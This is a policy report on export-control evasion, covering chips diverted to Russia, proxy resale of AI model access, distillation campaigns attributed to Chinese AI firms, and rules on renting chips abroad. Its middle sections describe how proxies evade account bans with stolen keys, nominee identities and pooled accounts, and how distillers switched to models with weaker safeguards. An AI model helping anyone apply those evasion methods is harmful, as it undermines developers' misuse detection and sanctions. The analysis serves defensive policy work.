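In their defence, the companies emphasised the scale of their sales. Texas Instruments makes tens of billions of chips a year for more than 100,000 customers. It had also cut its distributors to eight and raised direct sales from 35% of revenue in 2019 to about 75% in 2023, which gives it a better view of its buyers. AMD said it had turned away a new company with no web presence because its staff recognised a pattern common among companies that supply Russia.

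### Penalties since January 2025

In December 2024 the same subcommittee published a second report, this time on the regulator, the Commerce Department. It called the department's efforts "inadequate" and said they needed more funding, according to Fortune (2024).

Enforcement over Russia has been light since then. BIS imposed six corporate penalties for exports to Russia between January 2025 and November 2026, totaling $5.6 million, according to a law firm's count reported by YAC News. In the same period, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million over exports to China. The Justice Department also disbanded its Russia sanctions unit, Task Force KleptoCapture, in February 2025. In one of the better-known Russia-era cases, the machine-tool maker Haas Automation agreed in January 2025 to pay BIS and the Treasury about $2.5 million over what the Institute for Financial Integrity describes as alleged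 and apparent violations.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau's penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the figures above suggest that China cases account for most of the money. The expected cost of a leak to Russia therefore looks small to a chipmaker deciding how closely to inspect its distributors.

### Did the controls fail?

The controls did not keep Western chips out of Russian weapons. American companies made more than 70% of the foreign electronics in Russia's two newest jet-powered drones. The controls did not cause long delays for the Geran-4 either, since its newest parts were less than six months old. Russia even increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools, paying a premium of nearly 300% to buy them from China.

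The case for partial success is that Russia got less and paid more. The trade data support this fairly well for the listed goods as a whole. Even the less favourable KSE estimate implies a large fall in volume if prices rose as much as the 14-country study found, and the fall came while Russia's arms factories were expanding and needed more. CEPII's result and the doubts about official data are reasons not to give a precise figure for the fall. There is less evidence that Russia got worse goods. AMD's counterfeits point that way, as does the older Geran-2 drone, in which Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics by May 2026, though Chinese parts may work just as well.

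Higher prices hurt a buyer of machine tools much more than a buyer of small chips. At $1.72 each, the price in NuanQin's consignment, the 98 foreign parts in the Geran-4 would have cost about $170, and at four times that price, less than $700. Some of the parts surely cost more, but a government at war would be unlikely to cancel a jet-powered drone over a difference of this size. The controls could halve Russia's total imports and still leave enough chips for the missiles, because weapons plants can outbid civilian factories for what arrives.

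Resellers' mark-ups on AI access, like the cost of nominees, would add up for a company that needs millions of answers to distil a model, but a small group planning an attack would hardly notice paying even four times the usual price.

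## Resold access to AI models

Programmers in China can often buy resold access to an American AI model for less than the developer charges, whereas Russia pays extra for chips that have passed through several resellers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that the think tank ChinaTalk found Claude on sale in China for as little as 10 percent of the usual price, but cautions that ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. If the finding is even roughly right, a dangerous user may save money by buying through an intermediary.

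### How a proxy service works

A proxy service is a business that relays customers' requests to an AI model through accounts it controls. For example, a company in Shenzhen might want to use Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. The company can pay a proxy service and send its requests to the proxy's server. The server forwards each request through an account in someone else's name, perhaps in Singapore, and sends back the answer, so Anthropic sees only the Singapore account.

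A large proxy has thousands of accounts. It can spread one customer's requests over hundreds of them and send many customers' requests through the same one. One person usually ends up using a nominee's account, and the requests might eventually show what that person is doing, whereas a proxy's account might carry requests from three unrelated customers within an hour, such as one for help with a Python bug, one for a wedding speech and one about firewalls.

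Banning one account achieves little, because the proxy moves the traffic to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls these networks of accounts "hydra clusters". Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

Other businesses supply the accounts. Account farms open them in bulk, verification platforms provide phone numbers for sign-up checks, and identity brokers create false credentials. The Indonesian advertisements suggest that some sellers use real people's identities. The low prices come partly from free credits, unused quotas, student and corporate discounts, and subscriptions that several customers share. Proxies can also earn money by saving and selling their customers' conversations.

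Some of the resold access is stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that proxies use stolen credit cards and API keys, the codes that identify which customer a developer should bill. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help against a stolen key, because the customer on file is an honest company. The report also describes hackers who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

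Resale is often lawful. Amazon and Google sell Claude through their cloud services, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter give customers access to many developers' models through one account. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter, which passed the requests to Amazon's cloud, so even this ordinary purchase involved two intermediaries. The developer has agreed to such sales and can require the reseller by contract to enforce the developer's rules. A proxy, by contrast, conceals that it is reselling access. It may also be a customer of a lawful reseller, since Anthropic found that proxy networks spread their traffic across cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API.

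### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

A proxy can charge for an expensive model and secretly send the requests to a cheap one. Fang and colleagues test for this with questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model tends to give the same answer to such a question every time, even if the answer is wrong, while other models often give different ones. The test compares the proxy's answers with the official model's and flags the proxy if they differ more often than the official model's own inconsistency would explain. In trials on 16 models, it caught all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model.

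The researchers then tested 28 endpoints (each a particular model sold by a particular platform) across six unnamed resale platforms. They flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude. On one platform, the supposed Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers that differed from the official model's recorded answers on 43.8% of the questions, compared with only 1.3% for the official model itself. This gap is very hard to explain unless another model was substituted. Two of the other flagged endpoints were close to the threshold for flagging, and the researchers say that finding the cause of a mismatch requires further evidence.

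A reseller can also pass the test if it diverts only a small share of requests. In simulations, the diverted share had to reach between 15% and 55%, depending on the models involved, before two rounds of testing caught 95% of these resellers.

Cheap access was much more suspect. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the researchers flagged the cheap version on five platforms but the more expensive version on only one. So some of the bargains that ChinaTalk found may not have been Claude. The German research centre CISPA got a similar result from a proxy's "Gemini-2.5", which scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 84% through Google's own API.

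Still, three-quarters of the endpoints passed, including all six that offered GPT-5.4. The test costs about 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.6, so a buyer who wants the real model can afford to check. Fraud among resellers is therefore probably little more than a nuisance to a dangerous user.

### Distillation and the February 2026 campaigns

Most of what AI companies have published about proxies concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the new model can also learn from the original's internal activity if the owner permits it. An outsider normally has only the answers and needs a great many of them.

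On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic identified the company |
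|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other models' answers | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

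The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Over a month, that would be about 22 a day, which a programmer using a coding assistant could easily exceed in a morning. Anthropic did not say how long the accounts lasted, so the real daily figure could be quite different.

Use per account also varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and even with 999 it would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges per account. That is a lot for one person but normal for a business that has built Claude into its own software.

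The requests also looked like ones an ordinary company might send. In an example Anthropic gives, similar to requests it saw repeatedly, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning.

### What gave the campaigns away

Anthropic had to do account linking, which means identifying separate accounts that belong together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Elsewhere, hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill.

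OpenAI looks for similar signs. In a February letter to Congress, the company said it used machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or produce large amounts of AI-written data, according to Semafor.

Linking the accounts doesn't reveal who is behind them, so to identify the companies, Anthropic relied on metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), internet addresses and other traces of their computer systems. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Moonshot seems to have used several types of account to make the campaign harder to recognise, but it still left details that pointed to senior employees.

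Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly to new models, so a quick switch is weak evidence against a single account, but it is stronger evidence when thousands of accounts switch together.

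A more careful distiller could avoid some of these mistakes, such as shared payment methods, but would find it much harder to avoid sending a huge number of similar requests, because the training depends on them. A small group that wants help with a weapon doesn't need to send so many, and might send fewer in total than one of DeepSeek's accounts did.

Nobody knows how many campaigns went undetected, and even estimates for a known campaign can change greatly. In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In September, Anthropic put the number of exchanges for May to July at over 151 million. The periods only partly overlap, so either the campaign grew enormously in the summer or Anthropic had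 at first missed much of it.

### Larger campaigns and hidden customers

The September report attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Some of its figures allow a better estimate of how heavily each account was used. The last column shows the average number of exchanges per account per day.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
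| Moonshot, relaying its own customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |

A limit on request volume might catch Alibaba's accounts, which sent a request about every 100 seconds around the clock, but it would be useless against the other two. OpenAI found even fewer requests per account in a campaign that began in July, which it linked to Moonshot. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts, an average of four each. Those requests tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning, so their content was probably more revealing than their number.

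Proxy networks also have customers in common. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Proxies serve customers other than AI developers too. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Chinese resellers to get access for roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

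According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The proxy sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese ones, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran the proxy to collect the conversations. If so, the proxy's paying customers were producing training data for MiniMax.

SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic could not have stopped that purchase by screening its own customers, since a buyer of logs doesn't need an account.

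Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. This relaying matters most for identifying the end user. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person with what they thought was Moonshot's model. Another user, who had gone to DeepSeek, was an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry.

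Sanctions and regional bans aim to exclude users like these, yet neither had tried to evade anything. If asked whether they used Claude, both would have honestly said no. Anthropic learned about them from the content of their requests, which revealed a lot, including working passwords for a Russian government database. But it learned this only after Claude had received the requests, and a more discreet user might not have revealed their employer.

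### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic's February statement describes the metadata but doesn't include it, so outsiders can't check the attributions. OpenAI's attributions are no easier to check. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot.

Both companies also compete with the developers they accuse, which is a reason for caution about their claims, particularly the totals. Critics said that Anthropic wanted tighter regulation of its Chinese rivals. They also called its complaint hypocritical because AI companies commonly train on copyrighted work themselves, but that has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

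The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. This general statement of policy does not address the details about accounts and staff. Moonshot and Z.AI, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about later developments.

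Other evidence supports the broad account. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, and Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint warning in September. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies may have relied partly on the American developers' own data, which would make their warning less independent than it looks.

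Accounts from people close to the accused companies are harder to dismiss. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters in November that American safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work. That claim would make little sense if Moonshot did not distil American models.

### Sharing information between laboratories

A proxy that resells access to several developers' models leaves traces with each developer, so one may notice activity that another has missed. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, such as the internet addresses used in a campaign, with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. In the dating-app case, it notified the developers whose models the same operators were using for other tasks.

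The companies that dealt with Rah Roshd had no routine reason to share information like this. Shared indicators can still go out of date quickly if a proxy replaces its accounts within hours, but a shared finding about who runs the proxy should last longer. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation so it can act against the whole operation.

Companies don't always tell the public promptly when they cut off users. OpenAI cut off Alibaba-linked users in June, but other potential targets without a private channel to the company would have learned of it only when the Financial Times reported it in July. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many accounts it found through another laboratory's tips, which would be the most useful measure of whether sharing between laboratories works.

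Laboratories also have to strengthen their safeguards together. Anthropic says that Z.AI tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and then switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

### Signs that the defences slowed Chinese developers

Some newer defences make a model's answers less useful for training, no matter who requests them. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which gives distillers less to copy. Anthropic has also improved the software that detects and blocks distillation requests, and it can require identity documents from accounts that show signs of resale.

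Anthropic also seems to have looked for signs on users' own computers. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after it emerged that the tool was checking whether people were using it from China, according to Hale (2026), in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*. Because the tool runs on the user's machine, this kind of check might work even when someone connects through a proxy, but it is probably much less effective once everyone knows about it.

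The evidence that these defences have had an effect comes mainly from one Reuters story of 26 November 2026. The Business Times published a version of it as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in which two people said that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them attributed this partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the same story and reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy.

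This is reasonable evidence that the defences now slow Chinese developers somewhat. People close to two different companies said so, and Moonshot's change of target is consistent with their accounts. The evidence for how much time developers lose is weak. The claim about GLM-5.5 depends on one anonymous person, who might rather blame American safeguards than the company's own engineers. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the base model for Z.AI's stopgap release, GLM-5.4, and a project of that size can run late for many reasons. New US limits on renting chips abroad may delay it further, which would make the effect of the safeguards even harder to isolate.

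The defences that Anthropic announced in February did not stop distillation. Its own figures for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI add up to about 190 million exchanges between May and July, more than ten times the February total. Better detection may account for some of the increase. If the safeguards did slow anyone by November, it was probably mostly because of measures introduced in the summer or later.

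Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta is a partial success for Anthropic and OpenAI, and a smaller one for the United States if the substitutes are nearly as good. Some defences hinder other dangerous users more than others do. Banning a whole proxy network also cuts off any hacking unit among its customers, at least until the proxy finds new accounts, but summarising Claude's reasoning doesn't hinder a customer who only wants the answer.

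## Computing power rented through third countries

A company that can't copy an American model can train its own if it has enough advanced chips. The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet.

This was possible because American export controls apply to goods, software and technology that somebody ships or hands over, and a rented chip stays where it is. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took this position years before controls on AI chips began in 2022.

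A buyer who rents computing power has nothing to smuggle past customs. But renting can also give a government more control, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised BIS to check the largest users and refuse those on the Entity List, and to leave other Chinese customers alone for the time being.

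### From the chipmaker to the tenant

Nvidia sells some of its AI chips directly and others through manufacturers such as Super Micro and Dell, which build them into servers. A few large distributors also carry the chips and mostly supply a much larger number of small resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). A cloud operator buys the servers, puts them in a data centre that it or another company owns, and rents them to tenants, who may in turn rent their share to others.

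The data-centre owner knows who leases its floor space and how much power the machines draw, but it does not need to know whose work the machines do. The server maker may know only the operator. Only the operator deals with the tenant, so it is best placed to identify the end user, although it loses income with every tenant it turns away.

### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators also suspect it of diversion, meaning that it let the chips themselves go to a forbidden place or user. Export law already prohibited diversion when it still generally allowed rental, so each needs its own evidence.

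The investigation dates below come mostly from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The payment dates come from company and customs records cited by Bloomberg and summarised in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, signs a service agreement with Megaspeed |
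| 18 June 2024 | Apex pays Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance; Megaspeed starts importing Nvidia chips within a week |
| During 2024 | The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang; the Justice Department then takes over the criminal investigation |
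| 16 November 2026 | The two departments publish their statement |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List |

If the customs records are right, Commerce opened its investigation within about six months of the first imports. The department published this account while under criticism for acting late, so it had a reason to stress the early start. Nvidia seems to have stopped selling only after the government asked for its records, about a year after the imports began.

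The public warning took much longer. A distributor that checked Megaspeed against the Entity List in October 2026 would have found nothing, 16 months after American agents had inspected the company. Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), which may explain part of the delay. Politics may explain some of it too. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Commerce late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested the department might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The listing came within two weeks of Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive, which followed scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. (Nvidia has since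 reinstated him.)

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official notice, which refers to a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion but doesn't state that any diversion took place. Sellers now need a licence to supply these companies with anything subject to American export rules, and Commerce will normally refuse it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody had reported charges against it or Nvidia by 11 November.

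Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips", and promised to fight it. That could be true even if Alibaba had access to chips it was not allowed to import. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba, and that the payment was a deposit. Such deposits are standard for young cloud companies, which wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

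The legality of the rental is less certain than the 2009 advice suggests. In its new rule, Commerce asserts that exporting advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a licence. If Megaspeed bought its chips because Alibaba had paid for them, prosecutors might argue that the chips were for Alibaba. Morrison Foerster describes the department's assertions about earlier data centres as significant but contestable.

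Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). A separate inquiry into Megaspeed continues over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips had only passed through Singapore and that his government was asking Washington for more information, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Singapore enforces its own laws, not American export controls, so the police finding doesn't clear Megaspeed in the United States.

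The departments have not published what their agents found in June 2025. Finding every server in its place would have been strong evidence against diversion, but the agents would still have had to check contracts and payments to learn who was using the machines. Alibaba owned Apex openly, so a headquarters test would have identified it at once. As a rental case, Megaspeed therefore mostly shows what happened when operators had no duty to refuse such customers, and it is poor evidence of how well operators would detect a customer that hid its identity.

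### The rule in force since 19 November

The rule that closed this gap came out on the same day as the joint statement. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (Under a presidential order, the department now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

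The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will decide each application case by case.

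The rule restricts the tenant indirectly, by putting conditions on who may supply chips to the data centre and how the data centre may use them. It still doesn't treat remote computing as an export. The conditions on the chips continue after delivery. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys chips to serve local hospitals, and two years later rents most of them to a Chinese company. That change of use requires a licence, even if the operator never dealt with the original exporter.

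A second part of the rule covers five countries where BIS considers diversion likely: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced chips there now requires a licence, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files certain reports. Under this rule, BIS could have examined Megaspeed before its first chips arrived.

### How many chips count as significant

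The threshold is 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), the measure American export rules use for a chip's power. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000.

In an earlier rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below 21,000 TPP. A tenant would need at least 572 such chips to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832, so a tenant would need 758 of them. A tenant would need 286 chips of 42,000 TPP, or 143 chips of 84,000 TPP.

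Apex's deposit would have paid for 758 H200s at more than $600,000 each, far above what such chips cost. A deal of that size would almost certainly need a licence today.

The threshold is low compared with an earlier American one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. With 8-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, so reaching 10^26 would take a little over two years, and longer in practice because real training runs never keep every chip at full speed. The new rule therefore covers many tenants who could not train a model of that size in a reasonable time. It still leaves out anyone who needs only a few dozen chips, as a small group planning an attack might.

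The count applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance their work and copy data as a unified whole, so two unconnected sites count separately. Heim and Egan foresaw that customers might stay below a threshold by dividing their work among several providers, which they call structuring. They proposed that providers share information about customers close to the limit, using a method that would reveal only whether such a customer was also a heavy user elsewhere. Dividing the work is a real handicap for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it hardly matters for running finished models.

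Whether an operator exceeds the limit also depends on how its tenants' use is added up. If all its Chinese customers are counted together, ten start-ups with 80 H200s each would put it over, at about 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the counting method key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### What a seller has to know

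The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. The authorities can infer this awareness if a company ignored the facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. Red flags oblige the seller to ask questions, as they do for an ordinary exporter.

For example, a server maker gets an order from a new Malaysian operator whose only known customer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. If the server maker delivers without asking who will use the machines, it can't later plead ignorance, because it had an obvious reason to ask. If the operator had supplied a believable list of local banks and hospitals as customers, and nothing contradicted it, the server maker would probably lack knowledge even if the list was false.

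After a resale, Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what happens to the chips only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert them, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The foreign reseller is liable too, because American law still applies to the goods abroad. The US government can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but it normally needs another country to extradite the company's managers before it can put them on trial.

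The new rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries or Macau. A data centre therefore has to trace a tenant's ownership up to the parent company at the top and find out where it is headquartered. It also has to ask whether the tenant will pass computing power on to others, because the rule covers indirect access. It has to repeat these checks, since a tenant can gain new owners or customers.

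A shell company with a nominee owner can defeat this kind of search. But a large rental is harder to disguise than an AI account, because an Indonesian villager is not a plausible customer for hundreds of advanced chips, and the real customer has to pay a very large bill every month. An operator would probably learn more by asking where this money comes from than by checking a company register.

The rule doesn't require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model, and an operator can't tell from its billing records what data a tenant is using. Checking whether a recommender system fits the tenant's business would not help much, since a large online retailer such as Alibaba has a good reason to run one.

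Data centres already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips to expand, but weaker for one that is content to rent out its existing machines until they wear out.

### The cloud identity proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

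The US government had tried to identify cloud customers before. Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and requiring foreign resellers of those services to identify their customers. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 but doesn't seem to have made it final, and President Trump revoked the order a year later.

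Under the proposal, the government would have learned which foreigners, of any nationality, were renting American computing power. The new rule requires data centres to find out only enough to recognise tenants from particular countries. An operator therefore has no reason under the rule to report a group in Brazil or Turkey that wants to train a dangerous model, although the group could have appeared in the reports under the proposal.

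In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025. It still has to pass the Senate, where members have been working on other proposals, such as requiring Commerce to track AI chips. The November rule now does part of what the bill was meant to do, but a law would still make a difference because a later administration can withdraw a rule quite easily. The November rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the government never enforced.

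### Checking rented chips

Avellar and Grunewald examined ten methods that the government or companies could use within about a year to verify that buyers are obeying chip controls. They rated each method's effectiveness as low, medium or high. The last two columns below are judgements about how six of the methods would work against diversion and against a hidden Chinese tenant.

| Method | What the checker does | Their rating | Against diversion | Against a hidden tenant |
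|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Compares the chips' serial numbers with the records | High | Good, if nobody stages the visit | Little use |
| Random return request | Tells the buyer to send back particular chips at short notice | High | Good | No use |
| Response-time check | Measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server | High | Good once the chip is running | No use |
| Enhanced KYC check | Searches company filings for links to restricted parties | Medium | Some use before the sale | Good only if the filings are accurate |
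| Audit of capacity sold | Checks how much computing power each customer receives | Medium | Little use | Shows the tenant's size, but not who is behind it |
| Line-of-business check | Compares the stated use with the customer's known business | Low | Little use | Catches only a poor cover story |

All the methods with a high rating concern the chip's location, and a rented chip is where it should be. The response-time check, for example, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A chip moved to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, can't answer a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. But a chip in a Malaysian data centre will pass the test whether its tenant is a local hospital or the Chinese army.

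Inspections can also fail to detect smuggling. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to replace servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work and check the credentials of the people they meet. These checks would probably have exposed the scheme.

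An inspector also needs to know which chips a data centre is supposed to have. BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped in total, but its general record-keeping rules don't require data centres to keep an inventory. Only data centres in a special approved category have to keep one and report twice a year.

Enhanced KYC checks before the contract, combined with regular audits of capacity afterwards, are probably the most promising way to find hidden tenants. The checks might connect a tenant to a Chinese parent, and the audits would show when a supposedly small tenant had grown past the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to do much of this work because BIS is short of money and its technology is out of date, but no accreditation system exists yet. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald don't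 expect to be enough.

### Cost and lost sales

Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia will bear much of the cost of these checks. Wang (2026) anticipated this in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, before the rule came out. The licence requirement for the five countries adds to this burden unequally. A Malaysian operator needs a licence for its chips, while a nearby American competitor can avoid needing one by making sure the seller files the reports. No operator seems to have published an estimate of its compliance costs or of how many customers it will lose.

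Heim and Egan warned in 2023, before the new rule, that shutting out all Chinese customers would cost American cloud companies market share, send the customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own chips. The rule partly addresses the move to other countries by following American chips wherever they go, but a customer can still turn to an operator that uses Chinese chips. There is already some sign that the limits on remote access are encouraging Chinese chip development. ChinaTechNews reports that Alibaba is relying on its own chips to soften the limits' long-term impact.

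But Heim and Egan opposed a broad ban partly because the models of 2023 had not yet been shown to pose significant risks to national security, and they expected the government to extend the restrictions once models were shown to do so. Models in 2026 can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. By that standard, the case for covering more customers is much stronger now, though it supports checking large tenants from every country at least as well as singling out those from China.

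## How procurement networks have been detected

Sellers see only what buyers put on their orders, but banks that handle the payments, customs officers who open the boxes and soldiers who find crashed drones can each see something the sellers can't. Investigators also use informants and read suspects' email.

### Bank reports

American banks must tell the Treasury's FinCEN about payments they find suspicious. In June 2022, FinCEN and the Commerce Department asked them to watch for payments that might be for controlled exports to Russia, and to mark reports of these payments with a code so that investigators could find the reports.

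FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* covers the 333 marked reports filed in roughly the first year. They described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, though this total may include payments that never went through and may count some payments more than once.

The banks usually couldn't see which product a payment was for, so they relied on invoices, shipping documents and their own research into what their customers did. One report concerned an American maker of parts for fluid transfer systems. Companies in Russia paid it from December 2021 until October 2022, when the payments began to come from a company in Central Asia instead. One payment from Central Asia would have meant very little, but the change of payer was suspicious. The manufacturer's own accounts would have shown the same change.

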